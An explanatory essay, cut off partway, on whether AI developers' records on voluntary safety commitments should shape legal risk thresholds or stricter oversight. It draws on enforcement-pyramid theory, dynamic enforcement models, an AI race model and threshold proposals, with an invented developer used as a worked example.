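# Whether AI developers' records on voluntary safety commitments should inform external risk thresholds

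## Voluntary commitments, external thresholds and three ways to connect them

In AI governance, a voluntary commitment is a safety promise that a developer makes without being legally required to, such as testing a model before release or guarding it against theft. Large developers have made such promises to governments, the public and one another since 2023. Outside groups now track these promises and compile commitment records, which document the promises each developer kept, weakened, withdrew or broke. Over the same period, governments began to set legal thresholds, which are levels of computing power or revenue above which a developer has certain duties. These thresholds are external because a government or an international body sets them, rather than the developer. People disagree about whether a poor record should bring a developer under stricter thresholds or other stricter oversight.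 Part of the dispute comes from confusion, because "stricter" can mean at least three things.

### The main commitments

Most of the promises concern frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models at least as capable as the most advanced in existence. In order of date:

- On 21 July 2023, according to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight promises to the Biden administration, beginning with internal and external security testing before release. Eight more companies joined on 12 September, the date of the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024, as the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions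 and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024) shows.
- On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, another group of sixteen, overlapping with the first, agreed to the terms in the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company undertook to publish a safety framework and to name the thresholds at which severe risk would be intolerable. If it could not keep a model's risks below them, it was "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".
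- In 2025 the European Union's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models appeared. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes it in CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* as a voluntary document that spells out how signatories will meet four legal duties in the EU AI Act: model evaluation, risk assessment and mitigation, incident reporting, and cybersecurity. Signing is optional. The four duties are not.
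- In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order under which, as Newsday (2026) reported, developers may let the federal government vet their most advanced systems for up to a month before release.
- On 29 September 2026 Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes its four layers: internal controls on models, an internal team to check the controls, an independent external auditor, and a board committee to oversee them all. The Accord carries no penalties and names no supervising agency, as the National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out.

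Scoring a developer's record depends on the exact wording of these documents. The White House's 2023 *Voluntary AI Commitments* apply only to models more powerful overall than the company's current best, so a company that released a less powerful model untested did not break them. The companies also intended those commitments to lapse once regulation covered substantially the same issues. The Seoul signatories reserved the right to let their approaches "evolve" if they publicly explained the changes. A developer that loosens one of its thresholds and publicly explains why has therefore weakened a commitment without clearly breaching the Seoul text.

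The Accord at first had no deadlines, which made it hard to break. On 3 December 2026, the White House announced that the signatories would form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and would "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the same day. Outsiders can check whether a company has hired an auditor, but a company that misses the January review can say it only committed to "aim" for that date.

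### Safety frameworks and if-then commitments

Of the promises made in Seoul, the one to publish a safety framework has produced the most documentation. A safety framework sets out which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that tests models for such capabilities, compares the frameworks of twelve companies.

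Most of them centre on an if-then commitment, which says that if a model turns out to have a certain dangerous ability, the developer will have certain safety measures in place before it goes any further. The ability in the "if" half is a capability threshold. The rules on biological and chemical weapons in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in the version that METR quoted in December 2025, show how the parts fit together.

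OpenAI starts from a threat model, a plausible route from the model to severe harm. In this case, someone with only basic technical training uses the model to make a known biological or chemical agent. From this OpenAI derives a threshold called High, which a model reaches if it gives such a novice meaningful help beyond what the tools available in 2021 would have given. OpenAI then tests the model and tries to draw out everything it can do, since a weak test would miss the ability. If the model reaches High, OpenAI may not deploy it until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. A further threshold, Critical, covers a model that could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new agent, or that could carry out the whole engineering process for a threat without human intervention. A model that reaches Critical needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

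Such a commitment can fail in many ways. The developer can skip the test or run a weak one. It can interpret a borderline result in its own favour, raise the threshold as the model approaches it, or release the model before the safeguards are finished. The person making each of these decisions usually works for the company. CSIS reports that Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the Code of Practice's working group on technical risk mitigation, has insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework".

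The frameworks also differ in their commitments. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve, conditions for halting deployment in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. A company whose framework has no halting condition cannot break one, which makes companies' records harder to compare.

Some frameworks are no longer purely voluntary. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that most risk management is still voluntary, but that a few jurisdictions, including California, have begun to turn parts of it into law. California's Senate Bill 53, as quoted by METR, requires a "large frontier developer" to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that includes the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities. The company still decides where to set those thresholds.

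### Capability, risk, computing and revenue thresholds

A capability threshold concerns what a model can do, while a risk threshold concerns how much expected harm is too much, taking likelihood and severity together. An invented example of a risk threshold is a one-in-10,000 chance each year of an incident that kills more than fifty people. A model may be well over a capability threshold and still under a risk threshold because the developer restricts who can use it and its safeguards work.

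The Seoul commitments require signatories to say when risk becomes intolerable, but let them define that point by capabilities, risk estimates, safeguards, the deployment setting or other factors. Most have based their frameworks on capabilities. Testing for these is easier than estimating the probability of a disaster. At the same summit, 27 nations agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. American state laws go part of the way towards a risk threshold by defining catastrophic risk by its severity. California's law sets the level at more than fifty deaths or more than $1 billion in damage, as CSIS reports. It does not specify a numerical probability.

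The numerical thresholds that decide which developers the law covers are cruder. A computing threshold counts the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. This number does not directly measure danger, but a developer can calculate it before training starts, when there is no model to test. A revenue threshold applies to the company rather than the model, and spares small firms the cost of compliance.

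CSIS gives the main thresholds. Under the EU AI Act, basic duties on documentation and copyright begin at 10^23 operations, and four heavier duties begin at 10^25. SB 53 combines a computing threshold of more than 10^26 operations with a revenue threshold of at least $500 million gross in the preceding calendar year. The final version of New York's RAISE Act uses the same two thresholds.

The European threshold of 10^25 operations appears to cover about six times as many models as the Californian threshold of 10^26. CSIS cites estimates by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power behind large models, that three models were above 10^26 in May 2026 and around fifteen more were between 10^25 and 10^26. Both counts may well be low because developers disclose little about training.

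Computing power is only a stand-in for danger. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier Californian bill in 2024, he warned that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the large ones it covered. The EU addresses this problem by letting its AI Office designate a model below 10^25 operations as posing systemic risk, and the heavier duties then apply. This is about as close as the law now comes to moving a threshold for one developer, but the designation is based on the risk that the model poses. Nothing in CSIS's account indicates that a developer's broken promises are a reason for designation.

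### Three uses of a commitment record

Suppose a developer called Larkfield promised that outside experts would red-team each major model before release, meaning they would deliberately attack it to find weaknesses. In a hurry, Larkfield released one model before the experts had finished. They completed their tests six weeks later and found nothing alarming. A rival of the same size has no record of breaking its commitments.

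Four developers agreed at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit to open their models to testing before deployment. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites an April 2024 Politico report that three of them had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute the agreed access.

One response is to lower the level at which duties begin for Larkfield alone. If both companies plan to train a model with 6 × 10^24 operations, a little over half the European threshold, and the regulator sets Larkfield's threshold at 5 × 10^24, Larkfield owes evaluations, a risk assessment, incident reports and cybersecurity measures, while its rival owes none of them for a model of the same size. The regulator could also require safeguards from Larkfield at a lower level of capability than it does from other developers. To justify either measure, it has to believe that a model can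 be safe enough without these requirements in the rival's hands but not in Larkfield's, which is a fairly strong claim. A missed test is some evidence that a developer is careless, but no evidence that its next model will be more capable.

The regulator could instead keep the threshold where it is and check Larkfield more closely or ask it for more proof. Nothing would change for the two models of 6 × 10^24 operations, because neither reaches 10^25. Larkfield's record would start to matter when both companies built something larger, at 2 × 10^25 for example. Both would then owe the same four duties, but the regulator would accept the rival's own evaluation and require an outside evaluator's report from Larkfield, with earlier access and more frequent inspections. The Code of Practice lets signatories do without an external evaluator if a model is similar to one already considered safe, or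 if they cannot find adequate experts. A regulator could read those exceptions narrowly for a company that had already released a model before finishing its tests. Such moves to stricter oversight are called escalation, which at its most severe includes penalties and stop orders.

With a risk threshold, lowering the limit and asking for more proof are easy to mix up, and a little arithmetic separates them. All the numbers here are invented. Let the limit be one chance in 10,000 a year of a mass-casualty incident, the same for everyone. Larkfield's model would carry a chance of one in 1,000 with no safety measures, and the measures Larkfield describes would cut that twentyfold, to one in 20,000. The model passes, provided that Larkfield really runs the measures. If the regulator remembers the missed test and is only 70% confident of that, and if measures that Larkfield neglects do no good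 whatever, the expected chance is

0.7 × 1/20,000 + 0.3 × 1/1,000 ≈ 1/3,000,

which is more than three times the limit. Larkfield fails a test that the rival, with an identical model and a better reputation, would pass. Yet the limit has not moved. What has changed is the regulator's estimate of which side of it Larkfield is on, and Larkfield can change it back. It needs to raise the regulator's confidence to about 95%, and logs, outside test reports or an inspection might do it. If the regulator had lowered the limit itself to, say, one in 100,000, no amount of proof would have helped, because the model misses that mark even with every measure working.

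The remaining use of a record is as evidence about the whole industry. A legislature considers Larkfield's lapse along with everyone else's, decides that promises are an unreliable way to get models tested, and legally requires outside testing before release for every developer above 10^25 operations. The legislature needs only a convincing pattern across the industry, not an accurate ranking of companies. The outside groups that now grade developers on their commitments may be able to supply that pattern even where their individual grades are doubtful. The drawback is that Larkfield's rival, which kept its word, takes on the same burden as Larkfield. Illinois has recently approved a bill, S.B. 315, with a hard obligation of this kind, CSIS notes, while legislators in California and New York included third-party evaluation in drafts of their bills and then removed it. The companies have not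 ruled out such laws, at least in principle. The Accord, as quoted by The Tribune, includes the line: "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations."

### The main positions

Supporters of escalation argue that a developer's past conduct is evidence of how far to trust its next assurance, and that a regulator would be foolish to ignore it. Some would also lower the threshold for a developer with a poor record.

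Defenders of equal thresholds answer that danger depends on the model, not its developer's record, so the same threshold should apply to every developer. Many also want voluntary commitments kept out of enforcement altogether, because a company that can be punished for breaking a promise has a reason to promise less.

For advocates of binding rules the record is an argument against relying on promises at all, whoever made them.

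Supporters of self-regulation think public promises can regulate much of AI developers' conduct if existing law backs them. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomes the Accord on the grounds that companies keep their flexibility but may have to answer to the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, if they break their public commitments.

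## The case for stricter rules for developers that break their commitments

A regulator cannot inspect every AI developer closely, and it cannot know in advance which ones will keep their word. Supporters of stricter rules think a developer's record on past commitments helps with both problems. The regulator can use the record to help decide where to look first. And if developers expect a bad record to bring more inspections and heavier penalties, they have a reason to keep their next promise.

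This reasoning predates AI governance. Its best-developed versions come from research on regulating factories, mines and nursing homes, and a more recent model applies similar reasoning to a race between AI developers.

### The enforcement pyramid

For a long time, most regulators preferred to persuade companies to obey rules, while most academics thought companies would comply only if they faced tough penalties. Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) argued in *Responsive Regulation* that each approach fails on its own.

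John Braithwaite, a criminologist, interviewed executives and watched inspections in the pharmaceutical, coal mining and nursing home industries. He met managers who took expensive steps to comply with the law even where the regulator never prosecuted anyone. He also met executives who admitted that lawbreaking was widespread in their company or industry. Many people cared about both profit and doing the right thing, and which they put first depended on the situation.

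A regulator that only persuades will fail whenever a company is thinking mainly about profit. One that mostly punishes insults the people who were willing to comply, and companies start teaching one another how to resist. They look for loopholes, the regulator writes narrower rules to close them, and the rulebook grows without becoming more coherent. Taking companies to court also costs far more than talking to them.

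Ayres and Braithwaite's solution builds on work by John Scholz, who in 1984 modelled regulation as a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The regulator and the company both do well if they cooperate, but each can gain by exploiting the other. Scholz found that a regulator often does best with tit-for-tat, which means cooperating until the company cheats, then penalising it until it cooperates again.

The enforcement pyramid is tit-for-tat with several levels of penalty. The book's example, which would suit workplace safety or nursing homes, has six steps:

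1. The inspector persuades the company to fix the problem.
2. The regulator sends a warning letter.
3. It imposes a civil fine.
4. It brings a criminal prosecution.
5. It shuts the plant or suspends the company's licence for a time.
6. It takes the licence away for good.

The regulator moves to a stricter measure only when a milder one has failed, and returns to milder measures if the company starts to cooperate. The pyramid is wide at the bottom because most cases should end with the mildest measures.

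Larkfield, the invented developer, released a model before its outside testers had finished. The regulator would first ask what went wrong and agree a timetable for testing the next model. If Larkfield released that one early too, it would get a written warning, and after a third lapse a fine. If fines failed, the regulator could stop it from releasing models. After a few properly tested releases, the regulator would respond to any new lapse from the first step again. Throughout, Larkfield would owe these tests at the same level of computing power or capability as every other developer.

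Regulators need many levels of penalty because a company will ignore a threat it does not believe. An agency whose only power is to take a television station off the air will almost never use it, and the station knows that. With a range of penalties, the regulator can match each offence with one that the public and the courts will accept. Escalating penalties also discourage stalling, because a company that can negotiate for as long as it likes without the penalty rising does better by delaying than by complying.

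The penalties at the top of the pyramid may matter even if the regulator rarely uses them. Braithwaite and Peter Grabosky sorted 96 Australian agencies by how they enforced their rules, and found one cluster that had enormous powers but hardly ever used them. The Reserve Bank, for example, could take over banks but relied on quiet pressure. From this, Ayres and Braithwaite inferred that a severe final penalty makes persuasion more effective. They acknowledged that the data could not show whether these agencies achieved more than the others, so the theory is plausible but the evidence for it is slight.

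The White House Accord of September 2026 has almost nothing above the lowest level of enforcement that this theory describes, since a signatory that misses a deadline has little to fear from the next step.

#### From one company to the whole industry

Ayres and Braithwaite proposed a second pyramid for whole industries. At the bottom, the industry regulates itself. If that goes badly, the government moves to "enforced self-regulation", in which each company writes its own rules, and the government approves them and enforces them when the company does not. The next level is ordinary government rules with penalties at the regulator's discretion, and the top level is rules with automatic penalties.

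California's Senate Bill 53, which holds large developers to safety frameworks they write themselves, is close to the second level. On this theory, a pattern of broken frameworks across the industry would justify the next step up. Even the threat of that step could help, because Larkfield's rivals would have a reason to pressure Larkfield if its lapses could bring stricter rules for all of them.

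The first pyramid therefore supports closer oversight of one developer, and the second supports binding rules for every developer, but neither requires a lower risk threshold for a company with a bad record.

#### Does the pyramid suit AI?

Some features of AI development favour this approach. Ayres and Braithwaite thought regulators must rely heavily on persuasion where technology changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. Frontier AI fits that description. They also found that friendly inspectors learn more. Safety directors at mines would take an inspector aside to point out a hazard that head office had refused to pay to fix. Engineers who know that their company rushed a test might do the same if the inspector has the power to act on it.

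Outside groups that compile commitment records could also have a role. In *Responsive Regulation*, a summary on his website, Braithwaite warns that money will corrupt regulation if only the state and business take part, and he wants at least one third party involved. A published record would make it harder for a regulator to overlook a company's third or fourth broken promise.

Ayres and Braithwaite's theory gives some support for counting a broken promise against a company even if no law required the company to keep it. They wanted regulators to respond to how well an industry makes its private rules work, and a developer's record on its commitments is evidence of that. A poor record would be a reason for regulators to verify what the developer does instead of trusting it, but a fine for the broken promise itself would be harder to justify.

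The pyramid's main weakness here is that it may respond too late. A nursing home that fails one inspection can usually fix the problems before the next, but a developer that publishes the weights of a dangerous model (the numbers needed to run it) cannot get them back. Braithwaite describes starting at the bottom of the pyramid as a presumption, and a regulator could reasonably drop it where the first failure might be irreversible. The regulator would then require proof of safety before release from every developer, whatever its record.

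### Why watching past violators can work

The economist Winston Harrington found a reason to treat past violators more strictly even when he assumed that firms care only about costs, rather than having the mixed motives that Ayres and Braithwaite describe. In his 1988 paper, *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, he tried to explain why American firms complied with pollution rules most of the time, even though the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) punished few of the violations it found and the fines were small. Heyes (2000), in *Implementing Environmental Regulation*, cites Harrington's figures for Connecticut. In an average year, the state recorded 800 violations and penalised 21 of them, with an average penalty of $221.

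Harrington's explanation was that firms think about how the regulator will treat them later. This is dynamic enforcement, in which a violation today raises the inspections and penalties that a firm faces tomorrow. His model has two groups of firms:

- The ordinary group contains firms without a recent violation on record. The regulator inspects them rarely and fines them lightly or not at all.
- The watched group contains firms that the regulator has caught. It inspects them more often and fines them more heavily.

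If the regulator catches a firm in the ordinary group violating, the firm moves to the watched group. A firm in the watched group that passes an inspection has a chance of moving back. In each period, every firm decides whether to comply by trying to minimize its total expected costs, giving less weight to later costs.

#### A worked example

Suppose compliance costs 10 per period. The regulator inspects ordinary firms with probability 0.1 and watched firms with probability 0.4. The fine is 20, but only watched firms pay it, and a watched firm that passes an inspection always returns to the ordinary group. Each firm has a discount factor of 0.9, so a cost of 10 next period counts as 9 now.

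A watched firm that violates has an expected fine of 0.4 × 20 = 8. This is less than the 10 it would spend on compliance, so a firm that only thought about the present would violate. To see why it complies, take a firm that complies only while watched. Let W be its total discounted cost starting in the watched group, and O its total starting in the ordinary group. Then

W = 10 + 0.9 × (0.4 × O + 0.6 × W)

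O = 0.9 × (0.9 × O + 0.1 × W).

In the first equation the firm pays 10 now, then has a 40% chance of moving to the ordinary group and a 60% chance of staying where it is. In the second it pays nothing now, but has a 10% chance of getting caught. The solution is W ≈ 34.5 and O ≈ 16.4. The formulas in Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, give the costs of the alternatives:

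| What the firm does | Total cost, starting in the watched group | Total cost, starting in the ordinary group |
|---|---|---|
| Always complies | 100 | 100 |
| Never complies | 80 | 37.9 |
| Complies only while watched | 34.5 | 16.4 |

A firm's costs are lowest if it complies only while watched, whichever group it starts in. Compliance costs a watched firm 10 but brings benefits worth about 14.5. The firm avoids an expected fine of 8 and gains a 40% chance of returning to the ordinary group, where its future costs are about 18.2 lower. After discounting, that chance is worth about 6.5. Economists call the extra incentive from that chance "leverage."

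The same firm violates the rules when it is in the ordinary group, because compliance would still cost it 10, while the 10% chance of being moved to the watched group has an expected cost of only about 1.6.

On average, a firm violates for ten periods before the regulator catches it, complies for two and a half periods, and goes back to violating. It therefore spends 20% of its time in the watched group, and the average inspection rate is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.16. If the regulator spread the same inspections evenly and fined every violation it found, the expected fine would be 0.16 × 20 = 3.2. Complying costs 10, so no firm would comply. By concentrating its inspections on past violators, the regulator gets 20% compliance instead of none.

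#### The other 80% of the time

That result is encouraging for supporters of escalation, but the firm still violates in four periods out of five. This may be acceptable for ordinary pollution, where the aim is to reduce a total, but it is much less acceptable if a single violation could be catastrophic. If each period of violation carries a one-in-100 chance of an irreversible accident, there is about a 9% chance that the accident happens before the regulator first catches the firm.

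More inspections in the ordinary group would shorten the spells of violation but not end them. Even if the regulator inspected ordinary firms in every period, they would violate about 29% of the time. Compliance costs a firm that always complies 10 per period in either group, so the threat of being moved to the watched group gives it no reason to keep complying. The regulator would also have to fine violations in the ordinary group, and with a 0.1 probability of inspection per period, that fine would have to be above 100.

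Inspecting all developers at the same rate of just over 0.5 would also produce full compliance, because the expected fine would then exceed 10. But it would take about three times as many inspections. The scheme with fewer inspections may be good enough for a duty such as publishing a test report on time. If the duty is something like protecting a dangerous model from theft, the regulator would do better to fund frequent inspections of everyone.

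In this example, the threat of staying in the watched group works for compliance costs up to about 23 per period, nearly three times the expected fine. Above that level, the firm never complies. A developer that expects to lose a large lead by waiting for test results could easily face a higher cost. A regulator cannot always respond with larger fines, because statutes and politics limit them and no company can pay more than it owns.

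#### How far to trust the model

Cason and Gangadharan tested Harrington's reasoning on 114 Purdue University students, whose earnings depended on their choices. In one version, compliance cost 200 and the expected fine in the watched group was 150. Under the model, everyone would comply while watched and nobody would otherwise. The students complied 63% of the time in the watched group and 11% in the ordinary group. They tended to choose the cheaper option, but not every time.

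Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, a reply to Harrington under the same main title, pointed out another difficulty. Harrington's results depend heavily on firms being identical and on the regulator knowing their compliance costs, and they do not necessarily hold once those costs are uncertain. AI developers are few and very different from one another, and outsiders can only guess what a delayed release costs them.

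Other explanations also fit the puzzle about the EPA, so it does not prove Harrington right either. Anthony Heyes and Neil Rickman, in *Regulatory dealing*, suggested that the agency tolerates violations in one area in return for compliance in another. Suppose that a firm faces two rules, each costing 15 to follow, and a maximum fine of 10 per violation. If the regulator fines every violation, the firm breaks both rules and pays 20. If the regulator offers to ignore one violation in return for compliance with the other rule, the firm accepts and pays 15. In that case the agency's leniency does not depend on the firm's record.

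A variation by Joseph Greenberg adds a third group for habitual offenders, which they can never leave. Cason and Gangadharan report that this can greatly reduce violations, as long as inspectors never make mistakes. If inspectors sometimes fail a compliant firm, every firm eventually ends up in the third group and the regulator has to inspect them all in every period. Many of the developers' promises are vague enough for a grader to misjudge, so a scheme that escalates on the basis of commitment records needs to give developers a way to restore their standing.

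Increasing the rewards for developers with good compliance records may also help. *Optimal Regulatory Enforcement* (2024) models a system in which regulators reward firms with strong compliance records and firms can leave the regulated activity. In this model, the largest possible penalty is not always the best one. For AI developers, the reward might be a shorter review before release.

Regulators outside AI already use dynamic enforcement. *Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2018) describes how the EPA designates repeat air polluters as high-priority violators and imposes high fines on them. In that system, as in Harrington's basic model, a bad record changes how often the regulator inspects and how much it fines.

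### Penalties for broken promises in an AI race

AI developers, unlike Harrington's firms, compete with each other, so a developer that stops for safety tests may lose to one that does not. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) modelled this competition in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*. They compared penalties for all unsafe development with penalties only for developers that had promised to be safe and then broke the promise.

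In the model, two developers race to finish an AI technology that takes 100 rounds of work at normal speed. Each is either safe throughout or unsafe throughout. Safe development costs 1 per round, while unsafe development costs nothing and is 1.5 times as fast. In each round the two share a benefit of 4 in proportion to their speeds. Whoever finishes first wins a prize of 10,000, which they split if they tie. An unsafe winner runs a risk, r, of a disaster that wipes out everything it has gained.

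With these numbers, one developer's average payoff per round is as follows:

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is safe | 51 | 0.6 |
| Developer is unsafe | 152.4 × (1 − r) | 77 × (1 − r) |

If r is 50%, the bottom row becomes 76.2 and 38.5. Each developer then does better by being unsafe, whatever its rival does. This is again a prisoner's dilemma, because each developer gets 38.5 if both are unsafe but would get 51 if both were safe.

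The dilemma exists only when the risk is between roughly 33% and 78%. Above that range, developers tend to choose safety even without penalties. Below it, two unsafe developers do better than two safe ones because they finish sooner, so in the model unsafe development is the better outcome for everyone.

#### Adding commitments

Han and colleagues then let developers promise to be safe before the race starts. The promise takes effect only if both agree. A developer may commit and keep its word, commit and cheat, or refuse to commit and do as it likes. In one version of the model, a developer that kept its word can slow down a cheating rival as punishment, but doing so also slows itself. In another version, an outside institution punishes the cheater. Developers that never committed face no penalty in either version.

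The researchers modelled a population of 100 players who use these strategies and tend to copy whoever is doing better. They calculated how much of the time each strategy would prevail in the long run.

When risk was low, penalties for all unsafe development could push developers into safety measures whose burdens outweighed their benefits in the model. This happened where punishment was effective and placed little burden on the punisher. Penalizing only broken commitments avoided the problem because developers could decline to commit and continue without those measures. The commitment system also did better in many cases in the dilemma range. With peer punishment and a risk of 60%, it led to less unsafe development than penalties for all unsafe development across most of the punishment strengths the researchers tested.

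In the model, punishing fewer developers makes development safer, partly because most safe developers are safe only towards a rival that has also promised. If the rival refuses to promise, they race too, so it gains no advantage from refusing. The promise separates developers willing to cooperate from those that are not, and the penalty then deals with those that break it. Han and colleagues also tried a version in which these safe developers stay safe whether or not the rival promises, and the safety outcomes were similar.

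The penalty has to be effective. When punishing a cheat slowed the punisher as much as the cheat, some developers made commitments and then broke them. Han and colleagues suggest that damage to a developer's public reputation might serve as the punishment, and a published commitment record could cause such damage.

#### What this adds to the case for escalation

Of the research here, this model is the most relevant to AI developers' voluntary commitments. Its results suggest that if society wants safety promises to restrain a race, breaking one should have consequences. But the developers in the model are hypothetical, and three of its assumptions limit what a government could conclude from it.

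The payoffs include only what the two developers win or lose. At a 30% risk of disaster, two unsafe developers average 53.9 each and two safe ones 51, so the unsafe race counts as better. If it also caused the rest of the world an average loss of 3 per developer per round, counting that loss would reverse the result. Counting the deaths of people outside the company would shrink or eliminate the low-risk range in which unsafe development looks desirable, and so weaken the argument for leaving uncommitted developers alone.

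That argument is weak when the risk is high. At risks of 75% and 90%, safe development prevailed in the model whether penalties applied to all developers or only to those that broke a commitment. Someone who thinks frontier AI is very dangerous could therefore accept the model and still prefer rules that apply to every developer.

Developers in the model also know when they commit that they will face a penalty for cheating. The companies that signed the White House and Seoul commitments agreed to no such penalty. Han and colleagues distinguish their proposal from ordinary soft law for this reason. Their result supports new commitments with agreed penalties more than it supports punishing companies for breaking the old ones.

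### Proposals for AI developers

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) contains the most detailed escalation scheme for AI among these works. Vinicius Santana Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restricting open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, may push their use into places where nobody can supervise it. He proposes instead that AI chips record how much computing power a developer uses and that an international body check the records.

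His response to violations has three stages, which he adapts loosely from the practice of the International Atomic Energy Agency:

- After a first breach, the developer has to fix the problem and accept closer monitoring.
- If the breach continues, the international body suspends the developer's certification, which restricts its use of approved computing infrastructure.
- Serious or repeated breaches go to a multilateral enforcement body. Participating states could then impose export controls or cut off access to shared computing power.

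The last stage depends on governments because the body could not impose export controls. To prevent abuse, Gomes also wants to require several parties to agree before anyone can throttle a developer's chips or revoke its licence, and to let auditors outside government see the records.

Under this scheme, a developer would face closer scrutiny for a late or missing report, unusual patterns of computing, a credible complaint from a third party, or a training run above an agreed size. These triggers all concern the scheme's own rules, so breaking a promise made at a summit would not move a developer up a stage unless the promise was also one of those rules. The agreed size for a training run is the same for all developers, including those that have misbehaved.

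Gomes supports graduated penalties for breaking binding rules, and Han and colleagues support penalties for breaking promises that developers knew to be enforceable. Neither proposes a separate threshold for a developer with a poor commitment record. Ayres and Braithwaite do discuss regulating only one or a few firms in an industry, but their reason was that this could sometimes protect competition at a lower cost than regulating every firm.

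Developer-specific thresholds could still be justified because the other forms of escalation leave a gap. Closer checking works only if the developer has duties to check, and below the European threshold Larkfield owes no risk assessment that an inspector could examine. Yet a careless developer may do more harm with a model below the threshold than a careful one would with a model somewhat above it. If a threshold is right for Larkfield's more careful rival, it will be too high for Larkfield. Lowering it for Larkfield would extend the duty to assess risk to the company's smaller models.

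The argument has some force, but it justifies less than it appears to. Larkfield's record may be a good reason to ask what its smaller models can do and how it protects them. A regulator could require that information without imposing all four of the heavier European duties. If the answers showed that a model was dangerous, the EU's AI Office could already designate it as posing systemic risk, regardless of who made it.

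## The case for equal thresholds and for keeping voluntary commitments out of enforcement

Defenders of equal thresholds want regulators always to judge the model rather than its maker, as the AI Office can. If Larkfield and its rival each train a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, a terrorist with either model can do the same harm, so they argue that both companies should have the same duties.

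Other critics are more worried that a company penalized for breaking its commitments will make fewer of them or make them vaguer. This objection doesn't depend on the one about danger. Someone could want a single threshold for everybody and still support a fine for Larkfield, or could accept stricter treatment of Larkfield if the reason were broken laws rather than broken promises.

### Thresholds based on danger

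Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, explain how a government or company could derive a threshold from the danger a model poses. They see value in estimating risk directly, but the likelihood of a rare disaster is hard to determine. They mention one estimate that accidental laboratory releases could cause a global pandemic once every 560 to 13,000 years, and critics heavily contested even that range.

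For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, they therefore recommend measuring uplift, which is how much a model improves someone's performance at a dangerous task. An uplift study has four steps:

1. The researchers choose a scenario, such as a person with little training who plans a biological attack.
2. They give one group of participants access to the internet, and another group access to both the internet and the model.
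3. Experts score the plans that each group produces, for example by how likely they would be to succeed.
4. The researchers compare the difference between the groups with the threshold.

Raman and colleagues provisionally set that threshold at 25 percentage points. They regard the risk as intolerable if the model raises an attacker's chance of success by at least that much at any relevant stage of an attack. They chose a level between an effect that a study can barely detect and one that turns a novice into an expert. A threshold at the bottom of that range would discourage developers from running sensitive tests, and one at the top would leave no margin for error.

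Suppose experts give the internet-only plans a 10% chance of success and the plans made with the model 32%. The uplift is 22 points, which is below the threshold. But if the study was small, the plausible range might run from 14 to 30 points. Raman and colleagues think a range that includes the threshold should lead to a larger study, to find out which side the model is on.

Using the internet as the baseline also matters, because small increases in risk can add up. If researchers compared each new model only with the best one already available, three models in a row could each add 10 points and pass, even though the third would give an attacker 30 points more than the internet alone. Raman and colleagues warn against relying on such comparisons.

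A threshold for uplift still involves a judgement about how much harm is acceptable, even if nobody states it. Suppose one group a year attempts an attack, and a successful attack kills 1,000 people. A model that raises the chance of success by 25 percentage points then adds 250 expected deaths a year, or 25 a year if there is only one attempt every ten years.

None of these calculations depends on the developer's record. Raman and colleagues do want a larger margin of safety for models whose weights the developer plans to publish, but that margin would apply to every developer that publishes weights. They also argue that some thresholds should ignore a developer's safeguards, since users could get around virtually all of them when the paper came out. A regulator that took this advice could decide that the model was over the threshold without first deciding whether to believe Larkfield's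 account of its safeguards.

### Thresholds based on size

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, also propose a threshold that ignores a developer's record, but theirs depends on the company's size rather than the model's danger. In their sample law, a developer has regulatory duties if it spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The duties cover the company's activities as a whole, including how it protects its secrets and checks its staff.

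They have several reasons to prefer this to a threshold based on models. Training computation, the usual measure, has become a worse guide to what a model can do. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics. It was almost certainly too small to meet the computing threshold in the California bill that Newsom vetoed that month. Models like this get better results when given more time to work on a question, which a training threshold doesn't account for.

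Training computation is also getting harder to define. A developer may use one model to generate training data for another, or restart a failed run from an earlier point. A law would have to specify whether the extra computation counts, and companies would have a reason to arrange their work to stay just below the threshold.

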